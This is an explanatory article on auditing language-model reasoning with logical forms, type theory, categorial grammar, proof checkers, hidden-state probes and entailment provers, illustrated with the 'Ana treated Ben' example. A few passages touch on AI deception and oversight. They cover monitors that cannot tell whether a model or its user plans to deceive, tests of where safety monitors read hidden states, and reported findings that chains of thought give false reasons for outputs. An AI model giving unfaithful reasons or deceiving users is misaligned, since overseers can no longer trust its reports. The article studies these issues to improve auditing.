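# Typed and structured representations for auditing language model inferences

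## What does it mean to check a language model's inference?

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. People use these models to read contracts, find faults in software and prove theorems, which all involve drawing conclusions from information. Auditing an inference means checking whether its conclusion deserves the trust someone is about to place in it. This is hard to do in ordinary prose, which skips steps and has sentences with more than one meaning. Logicians, linguists and computer scientists have more precise notations. Logical formulas show the parts of a statement and how they relate. Type systems sort expressions into kinds and specify which kinds can be combined. Categorial grammars apply the same idea to language, deriving a sentence by combining the types of its words. It is an open question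 how much of a model's inference these notations can capture, both in the text the model writes and in the numbers it computes to produce that text.

### Where to look

An inference has premises, a step and a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Form* distinguishes two senses of the word. An inference can be the process in which a thinker draws a conclusion from premises, or it can be a set of propositions, one of which is presented as a consequence of the others. (A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, something true or false.) Logic mostly studies the propositions. An audit of a language model needs both senses, because the written propositions can form a valid argument even when a different process produced the answer.

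An auditor can examine a model's inference in three places: the answer, the chain of thought, and the hidden states. The answer is the easiest to compare with the facts, but it doesn't show how the model reached it, and a right answer may be luck. The chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, contains premises and steps in ordinary language. Hidden states come from the model's internal computation. A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. A hidden state is the value of this sum for one token at one layer. It is a vector, or list of numbers, with thousands of unlabeled entries in a large model.

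### Two sentences with the same words

"Ana treated Ben" and "Ben treated Ana" contain the same three words. Ana is the agent and Ben the object in the first sentence, and the roles are reversed in the second. This pairing of people with roles is called binding. A list of the concepts involved, {Ana, Ben, treat}, omits binding, so it is the same for both sentences.

If a model's vector for a sentence is the sum of the vectors for its concepts, it loses who does what to whom, because a sum does not depend on order. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of dogs that chase cats and cats that chase dogs, and notes that 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 raise the same difficulty. Safety monitoring can depend on this difference. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that plans to deceive its user with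 a user who plans to deceive the model. An alarm that responds to the set {model, user, plan, deceive} goes off in both cases or in neither. Negation causes a similar problem. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) observes that the concepts "kill" and "humans" may be active whether a system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", and argues on such grounds for interpreting models in terms of whole propositions.

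### Logical form and types

In 1879, the German logician Gottlob Frege published a notation that records which individual fills which role. Frege treated a verb as a function that takes individuals as arguments and returns true or false. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, "John admires Mary" becomes `Admires(John, Mary)`. Similarly, "Ana treated Ben" becomes `treated(ana, ben)`, and "Ben treated Ana" becomes `treated(ben, ana)`. The passive "Ben was treated by Ana" also becomes `treated(ana, ben)`, although its grammatical subject is Ben. A formula like these, which makes the parts of a sentence's meaning and their relations explicit, is the sentence's logical form.

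A type is a label that says what kind of thing an expression is and what it may combine with. A typing judgment, usually written `Γ ⊢ e : T`, asserts that the expression `e` has type `T` given the assumptions in `Γ`. Suppose `ana` and `ben` have type Person, and `treated` takes two Persons and returns a Proposition. Then `treated(ana, ben)` has type Proposition, but `treated(ana, 40 dollars)` has no type, so a program can reject it without using any medical knowledge. *Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) applies the same kind of check to written arithmetic, where adding a sum in dollars to a count of objects is a type error.

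A checker that tests only whether an expression has the type Proposition will reject ill-formed expressions but catch few other errors. For example, it accepts both `treated(ana, ben)` and `treated(ben, ana)`, so it misses an error that swaps the two people. Catching the swap requires either checking which statements follow from which or using finer types.

### Entailment, solvers and proofs

Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion cannot be false while all the premises are true. "Ana treated Ben" entails "someone treated Ben", but "Ben treated Ana" does not. In a world with only these two people, where the only fact is that Ben treated Ana, the premise is true and "someone treated Ben" is false. This world is a counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* sets out one standard account of validity, in which an argument is valid exactly when it has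 no counterexample.

An auditor can apply this account using a solver, a program that tries to decide whether a set of formulas can all be true together. The auditor gives the solver the premises and the negation of the conclusion. If these can all be true together, the inference has a counterexample, which many solvers will print. If they cannot, the conclusion follows. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure settles every such question for first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", so a solver for that logic cannot always give an answer.

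Entailment is also a strict standard. Someone who has seen only white swans can sensibly conclude that the next swan will be white, but the inference fails the check because the conclusion could be false. An inference can also fail because a premise is unstated. If Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son, nobody would object to concluding that Peter is Greg's cousin, but a solver will find a counterexample unless the definition of "cousin" is added as a premise. "Ana treated Ben, so Ana met Ben" also needs an unstated premise, that treating someone involves meeting them, and remote consultations may make that premise false. A failed check may therefore point to bad reasoning or merely to a premise that everyone takes for granted.

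A proof checker has the narrower job of verifying that each step in a finished proof obeys a rule. Many proof checkers rely on the Curry-Howard correspondence, which matches propositions with types and proofs with programs, so that checking a proof amounts to type-checking a program. Wadler's *Propositions as Types* (2015) traces the correspondence to an observation that Haskell Curry made in 1934 and William Howard refined in 1969. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

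Under this correspondence each proposition becomes a type of its own, and the types are now fine enough to separate Ana from Ben. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Type Theory* (2016) writes `p : Loves(John, Mary)` for a piece of evidence p that John loves Mary. Suppose in the same way that a clinic's billing rule provides a function

`r : treated(ana, ben) → billed(ana, ben)`

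and that the clinic's records contain an entry `e : treated(ana, ben)`. Applying the function to the entry gives `r(e) : billed(ana, ben)`, a proof that Ana billed Ben. If the entry is evidence for `treated(ben, ana)` instead, then `r(e)` is a type error, of the same sort that a programmer gets from passing a date to a function that expects a price. The checker rejects the swapped argument on its form alone.

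The correspondence was first worked out for intuitionistic logic, in which a proof of "A or B" must indicate which of the two it proves. An entry with smudged names that shows only that one of the pair treated the other is therefore not yet a proof of "Ana treated Ben or Ben treated Ana". Later work extended the correspondence to classical logic, which does not have this requirement.

### Reading the hidden states

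Hidden states aren't labelled with formulas or types, so researchers have to look for structure in them. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from hidden states. Researchers might record the model's hidden states on many sentences, some with Ana as the agent and some with Ana as the object, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If it succeeds on new sentences, the hidden states contain the information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can perform an intervention, in which they edit a hidden state and see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted, for instance whether the answer to "Who treated someone?" switches from Ana to Ben.

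Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need a property chosen in advance. It is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, drawn from a large learned set. Chalmers describes one from 2024 that had 34 million features for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 100 active at a time. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge. But an autoencoder returns only a list of active features, and a list with one feature for Ana, one for Ben and one for treating is again a bag of concepts.

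Experiments on sentence pairs like Ana and Ben's have given mixed results. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared each of 94 sentences, such as "the lawyer saved the author", with its passive version, which keeps the meaning, and with a version that swaps the two people. In all four models tested (BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B, all small or old by now), the vector for the original sentence was closer to the vector for the swapped sentence than to the one for the passive. Human raters judged the passive to be more similar. A second experiment, with more varied sentences, found little evidence that any subset of hidden units captured who did what to whom, but some of BERT's attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) did.

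Dawlah and colleagues obtained a much clearer signal from three newer models, Qwen3.6-27B and two versions of Gemma 3. They varied role and word order independently, so that a probe could not succeed from word order alone. Linear probes on the full residual stream recovered the roles almost perfectly. Other researchers had proposed that safety monitors use the "workspace", a small part of the stream, because it translates readily into words. Probes on the workspace did worse than probes on a random subspace of equal size. Editing the workspace shifted what two of the three models reported about roles, but changed the binding itself no more than control edits of equal strength did. Deleting the workspace's most active directions damaged binding in one model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, and did no binding-specific damage in the other two.

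The two studies used different models, sentences and tokens, so we cannot tell which of these differences explains the gap between their results. They also measured partly different things. Overall similarity depends on whatever dominates a vector, while a probe can detect a property that contributes very little to it. A model may therefore represent who treated whom somewhere that an auditor's monitor does not measure.

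### Five properties that "checked" can mean

When someone reports that a machine has checked a model's reasoning, they may be referring to any of five properties, each of which can fail while the other four hold. The cases below use this argument: anyone who treats a person bills that person; Ana treated Ben; so Ana billed Ben. In each case, the only faults are the ones mentioned.

*The expression is well formed.* The program that translates the argument into logic drops a comma and writes `treated(ana ben)`. The checker refuses the line, although the reasoning was fine and restoring the comma is enough to fix it. (Strictly, a string that is no formula cannot be true or entail anything, so the other four properties belong here to the argument that the translator was plainly trying to write down.)

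One check is whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Suppose a model reasons backwards from the rule that anyone who treats a person bills that person. Given that Ana billed Ben, it concludes that Ana treated him. Both premises are true, and the conclusion may be too, but it does not follow, because Ana could have billed Ben for a missed appointment. A solver finds this counterexample immediately.

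One way to check an inference is to ask whether its premises are true. Suppose a clinic's records show that Ben is the doctor and treated Ana, but the model misreads them and starts from "Ana treated Ben". It then reasons validly to "Ana billed Ben". Every solver and proof checker would accept the argument, so finding the error requires comparing the premise with the records.

*The formal version must mean the same as the text.* Suppose Ana and Ben are both doctors, and each treated the other last year. The model writes that Ana was treated by Ben, so Ben billed Ana. The translator misreads the passive and produces `treated(ana, ben)` and `billed(ana, ben)`. These formulas are well formed, the premises are true and the proof is valid, but it proves that Ana billed Ben, while the model had concluded that Ben billed Ana.

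*The text reflects what the model computed.* Suppose a model always names the first person mentioned in the record as the biller. Given "Ana treated Ben", it writes out the original argument in full, and each line passes every check so far. But the model did not use the billing rule to produce the answer, since it would name Ben if the record said "Ben was treated by Ana". Checks on the text alone cannot reveal this. Rewording the record might, and so might intervening on the hidden states that encode who treated whom, if the answer did not change.

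That last failure also occurs in real models. Chalmers cites findings from 2023 that chains of thought often give false reasons for a model's output, and expects them to leave out a good deal too. Perrier concedes that the reasoning traces in the typed chain-of-thought experiments may not have driven the model's output. A chain of thought can affect the answer, since the model takes its own earlier words as input, but it can do so without accurately describing the model's computation.

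Research on checkable inference follows two routes. The first translates the model's sentences into logical forms or typed terms and passes them to a solver or a proof checker. If the translation is right, this can establish that an expression is well formed and that a conclusion follows. The second uses probes, interventions and autoencoders to look for structure in the model's hidden states, which can give evidence about whether the written reasoning matches the process that produced it. Neither route can establish whether Ana treated Ben, which has to be checked against the clinic's records.

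## How do grammatical types turn a sentence into a logical form?

A program needs explicit rules to turn "Ana treated Ben" into `treated(ana, ben)`, and an auditor who relies on the formula has good reason to inspect them. Categorial grammar provides such rules by giving every word a type, which determines what the word can combine with and how their meanings combine.

### Types for words

The mathematician Joachim Lambek published the most influential version in 1958, building on work by Kazimierz Ajdukiewicz and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Typelogical Grammar*, Lambek wanted an algorithm that separates sentences from non-sentences, in natural languages as well as formal ones. The system, now known as the Lambek calculus, starts from a few basic types: S for a sentence, NP for a noun phrase such as "Ana" or "the doctor", and N for a common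 noun such as "doctor". Slashes build the other types needed here. An expression of type `X/Y` combines with a Y on its right to form an X. An expression of type `X\Y` combines with a Y on its left to form an X. (Lambek wrote this leftward type as `Y\X`, and many authors still do.) Two application rules carry out the combinations:

- forward application: `X/Y` followed by `Y` gives `X`
- backward application: `Y` followed by `X\Y` gives `X`

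"The" has type `NP/N` because it forms a noun phrase with a noun on its right. "Slept" has type `S\NP`. A transitive verb such as "treated" takes a noun phrase on each side, so its type is `(S\NP)/NP`. It combines with its object first, then with its subject.

Each word also has a meaning, which linguists often write as a lambda term. λx marks x as a blank, and applying the term to an argument fills the blank. "Treated" means `λy.λx.treated(x, y)`, where y is the person treated and x is the person who treats them. The derivation takes two steps.

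| Words | Type | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | `NP` | `ana` | lexicon |
| treated | `(S\NP)/NP` | `λy.λx.treated(x, y)` | lexicon |
| Ben | `NP` | `ben` | lexicon |
| treated Ben | `S\NP` | `λx.treated(x, ben)` | forward application |
| Ana treated Ben | `S` | `treated(ana, ben)` | backward application |

Swapping the names to get "Ben treated Ana" changes the meanings but leaves every type and every step the same. The phrase "treated Ana" is `λx.treated(x, ana)`, and the sentence becomes `treated(ben, ana)`. Like the type Proposition, S does not show who treated whom, so the lambda term has to record this. "Ana Ben treated" has no derivation from these entries because no noun phrase follows the verb.

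### Meanings that combine as the syntax does

Around 1970 the logician Richard Montague argued that a single mathematical theory could cover both English and the artificial languages of logic. Its central principle, compositionality, is that the meaning of a phrase depends only on the meanings of its parts and how the grammar combines them. Montague made this exact by requiring a homomorphism from syntax to meaning, a mapping that gives every way of combining expressions a matching way of combining meanings.

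A categorial grammar maps each grammatical type to a semantic type. NP maps to e, the type of individuals, and S maps to t, the type of truth values. N maps to e → t, the type of functions from individuals to truth values. Both `X/Y` and `X\Y` map to functions from Y-meanings to X-meanings. "Treated" therefore has the semantic type e → (e → t), and each application step in the syntax corresponds to applying a function to an argument.

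The term `λy.λx.treated(y, x)`, with the people reversed, has the same semantic type as the correct term. A lexicon with this entry would reverse who treated whom in every sentence that uses the verb. No type check would catch the mistake, so someone has to read the lexicon to find it.

Compositionality also gives a clear account of some ambiguities. Moot (2016), in *The Grail theorem prover*, works through "Every student aced some exam", which has two derivations. One of them yields

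`∀x(student(x) → ∃y(exam(y) ∧ aced(x, y)))`

which allows each student a different exam. The other yields a formula on which all of them aced the same one. Neither derivation is wrong, so an auditor who receives one formula should know that the other exists. Quantifiers such as "every" also expose a weakness of Lambek's system. As Moot shows, "every" needs a further lexical entry for "Alyssa gave every student a difficult exam", where the phrase stands in the middle of the sentence, and other positions call for still more entries. Much of the research since the 1980s has gone into removing this kind of duplication.

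### A parse that is also a proof and a program

Type-logical grammar, the tradition that descends most directly from Lambek, reads the slashes as implications. The type `(S\NP)/NP` then means "given an NP on the right, and then an NP on the left, S". Application becomes modus ponens, the rule that derives B from A and "if A then B". "Ana treated Ben" counts as a sentence if the logic can prove

`NP, (S\NP)/NP, NP ⊢ S`

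so parsing is a form of theorem proving. By the Curry-Howard correspondence, the proof is also a program. Each modus ponens step applies a function to an argument, and running the program on the three word meanings returns `treated(ana, ben)`. Johan van Benthem worked out this reading of Lambek's derivations in 1983, and *Constructive Type-Logical Supertagging with Self-Attention Networks* (2019) relies on it to pass directly from a syntactic derivation to a program that computes the meaning.

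In Lambek's system, each word supplies a premise, and a proof must use every premise exactly once. Ordinary logic lets a proof leave premises unused, so a grammar based on it would accept "Ana treated Ben Ben" by leaving one "Ben" unused.

Such a proof has type S, the type of every declarative sentence, and would be just as valid if Ana had never met Ben. It is therefore not evidence that Ana treated Ben, unlike the clinic's entry of type `treated(ana, ben)`.

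Searching for these proofs one step at a time is wasteful, because many proofs differ only in the order of their steps. Proof nets, which come from linear logic, avoid this problem by representing a proof as a graph. The proof net for "Ana treated Ben" is built from a list of basic types, each marked as supplied or needed. Ana and Ben each supply an NP, the verb needs two NPs and supplies an S, and the sentence as a whole needs an S. A parse links every supply to a need of the same type, under conditions which guarantee that the graph corresponds to a proof. The NPs can be linked in two ways, which yield `treated(ana, ben)` and `treated(ben, ana)`. Lambek's logic takes word order into account and allows only the first, while a logic that ignores order allows both.

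Konstantinos Kogkalidis and colleagues use an order-free logic of this kind in their neural parser. One network assigns types to words and another chooses the links. The type system can confirm that the result is a proof, but in a sentence like Ana and Ben's, the second network determines who treated whom. *Perspectives on neural proof nets* (2022) reports successful use of the method on Dutch and French collections. On the French collection, neural networks gave 95.9% of words the right type, up from 88.8% with an older statistical method.

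### Combinatory Categorial Grammar

Mark Steedman's Combinatory Categorial Grammar (CCG) keeps the application rules and adds a few others. With application alone, "Ana treated" is not a unit, because the verb must combine with its object before its subject. But such strings often act as units in English, as in "the patient whom Ana treated". *Something Old, Something New* (Clark, 2021) explains the two extra rules that handle such strings.

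Type-raising turns a noun phrase into a function that applies to verb phrases. "Ana" changes from `NP` to `S/(S\NP)`, a sentence missing its verb phrase, and its meaning changes from `ana` to `λP.P(ana)`. Composition chains two functions, so that `X/Y` followed by `Y/Z` gives `X/Z`. Together they produce:

| Words | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (type-raised) | `S/(S\NP)` | `λP.P(ana)` |
| treated | `(S\NP)/NP` | `λy.λx.treated(x, y)` |
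| Ana treated | `S/NP` | `λy.treated(ana, y)` |

The unfinished phrase "Ana treated" has type `S/NP`, a sentence that lacks a noun phrase on its right. Its meaning, `λy.treated(ana, y)`, has Ana as the agent and a blank for the person treated. "Ben treated" has the same type but the meaning `λy.treated(ben, y)`. "Whom" can combine with an `S/NP` directly. If "Ben" follows "Ana treated" instead, forward application gives `treated(ana, ben)`, as in the earlier derivation.

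Changing the order of steps in this way does not change the meaning, but the different parses of a truly ambiguous sentence do differ in meaning. In "Ana treated the man with the laser", "with" has one type if Ana used the laser and another if the man was holding it, and the two parses produce different formulas.

### Parsing a model's output as it appears

Language models also work from left to right. After "Ana treated", a model will usually give high probability to words that begin a noun phrase, which is what the type `S/NP` requires next. Pareschi (2026), in *From Dependency to Compositionality*, bases an auditing proposal on this parallel. A CCG parser would give each sentence of the model's output a derivation and a lambda term, so that every part of the formula can be traced to a lexical entry or a grammar rule. The simpler version runs the parser after the model has finished writing,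 while a more ambitious one would run it alongside the model and update the type after every word.

Pareschi makes no claim about model internals and says that models need not implement CCG. The paper, dated July 2026, reports no experiments. Its main example pairs the types for "John loves Mary" with the continuations a model would expect, but these expectations are plausible descriptions rather than measured probabilities. A system that handles whole passages is left to future work.

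The proposed checks have a compositional layer, which detects missing arguments and mismatched types, and a content layer, which then compares well-typed formulas with an outside source. Pareschi illustrates the content layer with "The Aztec god Zeus loved Europa", which has a faultless derivation. By the fourth word, the partial formula implies `aztec(zeus)`, and a program could look this up in a reference work before reading the verb. Pareschi also describes a commercial model that named Elijah as Esau's brother. The parse isolates the description "the brother of Esau", and looking this up in an encyclopedia would give Jacob.

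For fluent English, the content layer would probably have to catch most errors, because current models seldom leave out an object and "Ben treated Ana" passes the compositional layer whether or not it is true. The parse allows a more exact query, since `treated(ana, ben)`, unlike a list of keywords, excludes records in which Ben treated Ana. It also shows whether the output asserts a claim or only mentions it. In "Ana denies that she treated Ben", the claim is within the scope of "denies", so it should not trigger the check. Pareschi leaves it to implementers to detect such contexts and translate formulas into database queries.

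Checking after every word can also flag a conflict too early. "Ana treated Ben" is a complete sentence and might conflict with the records, but the next words could be "'s sister". Pareschi similarly acknowledges that a parser that commits too early may block a continuation it would later have allowed. For natural language, Pareschi therefore prefers adjusting a model's word probabilities to forbidding words outright.

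Pareschi uses the Curry-Howard correspondence to extend the idea to code. The example is a function in Solidity, a language for blockchain programs. In the deployed version, only the contract's owner can change the minimum deposit, the new amount must exceed a threshold, and the function records the change as an event. A model's version keeps the ownership check but omits the threshold and the event. Solidity's own types do not cover these requirements, so the compiler accepts the model's version. Pareschi writes out richer types that do cover them, and the model's version does not match those types.

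Pareschi wrote these types by hand, though. A working checker would need a typed lexicon for Solidity and a specification or trusted implementation to supply the expected type. It would also have trouble with faults that span several functions, such as reentrancy, in which an outside program calls back into a contract before the contract has updated its state. In 2016 this flaw cost an investment fund, The DAO, about a third of its holdings. For the database language SQL, Pareschi suggests that types could catch queries that join tables on keys that do not exist, but does not work through an example.

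### How accurate are the parsers?

Any such scheme inherits the parser's mistakes. CCG parsing begins with supertagging, in which a program picks a type for each word. The grammar that Clark uses has about 1,300 word types, while a conventional part-of-speech scheme has about 50 tags. Choosing among these types resolves so much of the structure that researchers describe supertagging as "almost parsing". *Dynamic ordering in sequence generation in Transformers* (2026) still treats it as the step that determines the final parse's accuracy.

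The standard test is CCGbank, a CCG version of a hand-parsed collection of newspaper sentences. Clark records a rise in supertagging accuracy from 91.5% in 2007 to 96.2% in 2020, when researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT for the task. The sentences average 20 to 25 words, so even 96.2% accuracy means almost one wrong type per sentence. Parsers compensate by keeping several candidate types for words whose type is uncertain. Clark's own parser, which combines neural networks with a symbolic grammar, reached an F-score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 92.9% on the links between words and their arguments. It got every link right in 54.1% of sentences. If errors were independent, a five-sentence argument would be parsed perfectly only about 5% of the time. However, many errors would not affect the conclusion, and short sentences are easier to parse.

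The sentence about Ana and Ben is one of the easier kinds to parse. Clark's parser had F-scores of 95.5% on the subjects of ordinary transitive verbs and 96.0% on their objects. Its F-scores were about 85% on prepositions that modify verb phrases, such as "with" when Ana uses the laser.

Supertaggers can be much less accurate on text from other fields. *Revisiting Supertagging for Faster HPSG Parsing* (2023) cites a supertagger with a finer set of types that scored 95.5% on text like its training data, 92.4% on Wikipedia and 81% on biomedical sentences. Pareschi is more optimistic. Modern supertaggers can infer the type of an unfamiliar word from its context, and researchers had already adapted a CCG parser to biomedical text by 2009. Adaptation may well close much of the gap, but someone auditing clinical records shouldn't assume the accuracy reported for newspaper text without testing for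 it.

### From formulas to inferences

Several systems go from sentences to proofs. *Determining Semantic Textual Similarity using Natural Deduction Proofs* (2017) describes one called ccg2lambda. It parses each sentence with CCG, builds a formula from hand-written meaning templates, and passes the formulas to the proof assistant Coq.

*LangPro* (Abzianidze, 2017) presents another system, which keeps its formulas closer to English and looks for counterexamples. Like a solver, it assumes that the premise is true and the conclusion false. It then applies rules from a set of about 80 and reports an entailment if every possible situation leads to a contradiction. A parallel search tests whether the two sentences contradict each other.

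Researchers have tested both systems on SICK, a set of about 10,000 sentence pairs that annotators labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. LangPro scored 82.1%, close to the human average, which Abzianidze puts at about 84%. Fewer than 3% of its entailment and contradiction answers were wrong. It also scored 87% on the commonly used sections of FraCaS, a set of logically complex problems that require little knowledge of word meanings.

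SICK does need such knowledge, and *Acquisition of Phrase Correspondences using Natural Deduction Proofs* (2018) measures how much difference it makes. In the results below, precision is the share of a system's entailment and contradiction verdicts that were right, and recall is the share of actual entailments and contradictions that it found.

| System on SICK | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
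| ccg2lambda, no added axioms | 98.9% | 46.5% | 76.7% |
| ccg2lambda, word axioms | 97.1% | 63.6% | 83.1% |
| ccg2lambda, word and phrase axioms | 84.2% | 77.3% | 84.3% |
| LangPro (earlier version) | 98.0% | 58.1% | 81.4% |
| Neural network (GRU) | not given | not given | 87.1% |

Without added knowledge, ccg2lambda was rarely wrong when it found a proof, but it missed more than half of the cases. It could not prove "some people are walking" from a sentence about a group of explorers walking through grass, because it had no axiom stating that explorers are people. Learning axioms from examples filled many of these gaps but also created new errors. From a pair of sentences about a man on a sport bike, the system learned that every man is a biker. It also learned that whatever jumps is in the air. Using both axioms, it wrongly judged that "A man is jumping into an empty pool" contradicts "There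 is no biker jumping in the air".

The most accurate version of ccg2lambda is therefore not necessarily the best for an audit. Adding phrase axioms to word axioms raised accuracy by 1.2 points but also raised the share of wrong verdicts from about 3% to about 16%. An auditor can send an unproved inference to a human reviewer, but may accept a false proof without review.

Judged on accuracy alone, the provers also look weak beside statistical methods. Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo (2026), in *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment*, compare systems on a relabelled version of SICK that separates strict logic from common sense. On the logic labels, two versions of ccg2lambda scored 75.6% and 76.3%, LangPro scored 75.5%, and a simple classifier with 17 hand-designed features scored 81.3%. All three prover scores fell to about 74% on the common-sense labels.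 An auditor can inspect the classifier's features, but the classifier produces no checkable proof of its verdict.

Parse errors are the other main source of failure. In "There is no man exercising", two widely used parsers parsed "man exercising" as a compound noun meaning a kind of exercising, which obscures the contradiction with "A man is exercising". *Consistent CCG Parsing over Multiple Sentences for Improved Logical Reasoning* (2018) fixes this case by choosing the parses of both sentences together, so that the clearer one guides the other. LangPro gained roughly half a point from this in an older version and a tenth of a point in a newer one. LangPro already repairs some parser output with 13 hand-written rewriting rules, one of which turns "nobody" into "no person".

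A language model could also skip the grammar and write the formula directly. Funakura, Kim and Mineshima (2025) tested this on SICK sentences in *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing*, using a theorem prover to check whether each formula was logically equivalent to ccg2lambda's. GPT-5, with five examples and minimal reasoning, wrote well-formed formulas 99% of the time but equivalent ones only 51.4% of the time. T5-Base, a much smaller model that they fine-tuned for the task, wrote equivalent formulas 68.9% of the time. Some of its errors concerned roles. For a passive sentence about a rock "being climbed by a person", it recorded the rock and the person but not that the person did the climbing. The same error in "Ben was treated by Ana" would leave Ana in the formula without recording that she treated Ben.

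These scores measure agreement with ccg2lambda, whose formulas do not always match the meaning of the English sentence. Funakura and colleagues kept only formulas that had led the prover to the right verdict on a sentence pair, but a formula can pass that filter and still be inexact. For "A man and a woman are sitting comfortably on the bench", the reference formula introduces one bench for the man and another for the woman, without requiring them to be the same bench. A formula with a single bench would be closer to the English, but the prover would mark it wrong if a model wrote it.

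## Which logics and type systems can express what models say?

The formulas so far record plain statements about who did what. A language model answering questions about a clinic might also write:

- Ana must treat Ben.
- Carla believes that Ana treated Ben.
- Most doctors have treated Ben.
- Ben is tall.
- Ana's report is heavy and well argued.

First-order logic and Montague's basic types, e and t, handle all of these badly. Logicians and linguists have developed richer notations that handle them better, but these notations can make proofs harder to find and translations less reliable.

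### What the simple notations leave out

The obvious first-order formula for "Ana must treat Ben" is `must_treat(ana, ben)`. Nothing in first-order logic connects `must_treat` with `treat` or `may_treat`, so a solver cannot derive that Ana is allowed to treat Ben unless someone adds a premise linking the predicates. Belief reports don't fit first-order logic either, because its predicates apply to individuals, and what a person believes is a proposition.

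"Most doctors have treated Ben" means that the doctors who have treated him outnumber those who haven't. For a list of three doctors, a first-order formula can state that at least two of them treated Ben. No single first-order formula works for lists of every length, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* notes that this holds even if we consider only finite situations. Logicians can add "most" as a new quantifier and write `most x (doctor(x), treated(x, ben))`, but such additions usually make the logic incomplete. First-order logic is complete, which means that some formal system can generate all its valid sentences. A suitable prover will therefore find a proof of any conclusion that follows, given enough time. In most stronger logics, some valid inferences will have no proof in whichever proof system an auditor picks.

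"Tall" has no sharp boundary, but `tall(ben)` must be true or false. One remedy is to attach a measurement to a type. If `Human(185)` is the type of people who are 185 cm tall, "tall" can compare that number with a threshold. Chatzikyriakidis and Luo (2017), in their introduction to *Modern Perspectives in Type-Theoretical Semantics*, mention indexed types of this kind as a treatment of gradable words. Someone still has to choose the threshold. (Graded categories cause similar trouble inside models.)

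The formula `heavy(r) ∧ well_argued(r)` represents the report as a single object with two properties, but "heavy" describes the printed copy and "well argued" describes its content. This affects counting, since three printed copies of one report are three physical objects but one text.

### Events and their participants

In 1967 the philosopher Donald Davidson proposed that sentences about actions describe events. A later version, called neo-Davidsonian, gives each participant's role its own predicate, so that "Ana treated Ben" becomes

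`∃e(treating(e) ∧ agent(e, ana) ∧ patient(e, ben))`

"Ana treated Ben" describes a treating event `e` with Ana as its agent and Ben as its patient. (Linguists use "patient" for whoever undergoes an action, whether or not they are ill.) Swapping the names gives "Ben treated Ana". This is still first-order logic, so ordinary provers can use it. It helps with longer sentences. "Ana treated Ben on Monday" adds `on(e, monday)`, and a prover can derive "Ana treated Ben" by dropping it. With a predicate like `treated_on(ana, ben, monday)`, the prover would need an extra axiom for the same inference.

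Event formulas can also hide a translator's mistakes. If the translator leaves out Ana, `treated(ben)` is ill formed because `treated` needs two arguments. But the event formula with the same omission, `∃e(treating(e) ∧ patient(e, ben))`, is well formed, so a check for well-formedness won't catch the mistake.

### Obligation and permission

Modal logics have operators that apply to whole statements. Deontic logic, the branch that deals with obligation, writes `O(treat(ana, ben))` for "Ana must treat Ben" and `P(treat(ana, ben))` for "Ana may treat Ben". The usual definitions refer to possible worlds, which are ways things could be. A world is acceptable if everyone in it does what they should. `O(A)` is true if A holds in every acceptable world, and `P(A)` is true if A holds in at least one. If we assume that at least one world is acceptable, `O(A)` entails `P(A)` without an added premise.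 Logicians call the system with this assumption KD, or standard deontic logic.

In KD, "Ana must treat Ben" entails the odd conclusion "Ana must treat Ben or insult him", because if she treats him in every acceptable world, she treats or insults him in every acceptable world. This is a case of Ross's paradox. KD also lacks some inferences that people ordinarily make, as *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes. Most people would infer from "Ana may treat Ben or refer him" that she may treat him, but in KD `P(A ∨ B)` does not entail `P(A)`.

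Rules for what to do after someone breaks a rule are even harder to express. Suppose Ana must treat Ben, but must refer him if she doesn't. Ana treats Ben in every acceptable world, so we can't use those worlds to determine what she should do if she doesn't treat him. Conditional deontic logics solve this by ranking worlds from best to worst. The second rule becomes `O(refer(ana, ben) / ¬treat(ana, ben))`, which is true if Ana refers Ben in the best of the worlds where she does not treat him.

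### Nouns as types

Montague treated common nouns such as "doctor" as predicates. Aarne Ranta's work in the 1990s pointed to an alternative in which common nouns are types, and Luo (2012), in *Formal semantics in modern type theories with coercive subtyping*, developed it further. In this style, an auditor might declare

`ana : Doctor`, `ben : Human`, `treated : Doctor → Human → Proposition`

Now `treated(ana, ben)` has type Proposition, but `treated(ben, ana)` is a type error, because nobody has declared Ben a doctor. If Ben is a doctor but the declarations omit this, the checker may reject a true sentence.

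"Careful doctor" becomes a dependent type, which is a type built from other terms. Each of its members is a pair containing a doctor and a proof that this doctor is careful. If Ana has this type, `treated` can't be applied to her, because it takes a plain Doctor. Luo solves this with coercive subtyping. The type system's designer declares a function, called a coercion, from the narrower type to the wider one, and the checker inserts it where necessary. Here the coercion keeps the doctor and discards the proof. Another coercion, from Doctor to Human, allows Ana to be the person someone else treats.

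Luo also uses coercions for words like "book", which have a physical and an informational side. The type `Phy • Info` contains objects with both aspects and has a coercion to each. If Ana's report r has this type, the checker expands `heavy(r) ∧ well_argued(r)` to

`heavy(phy(r)) ∧ well_argued(info(r))`

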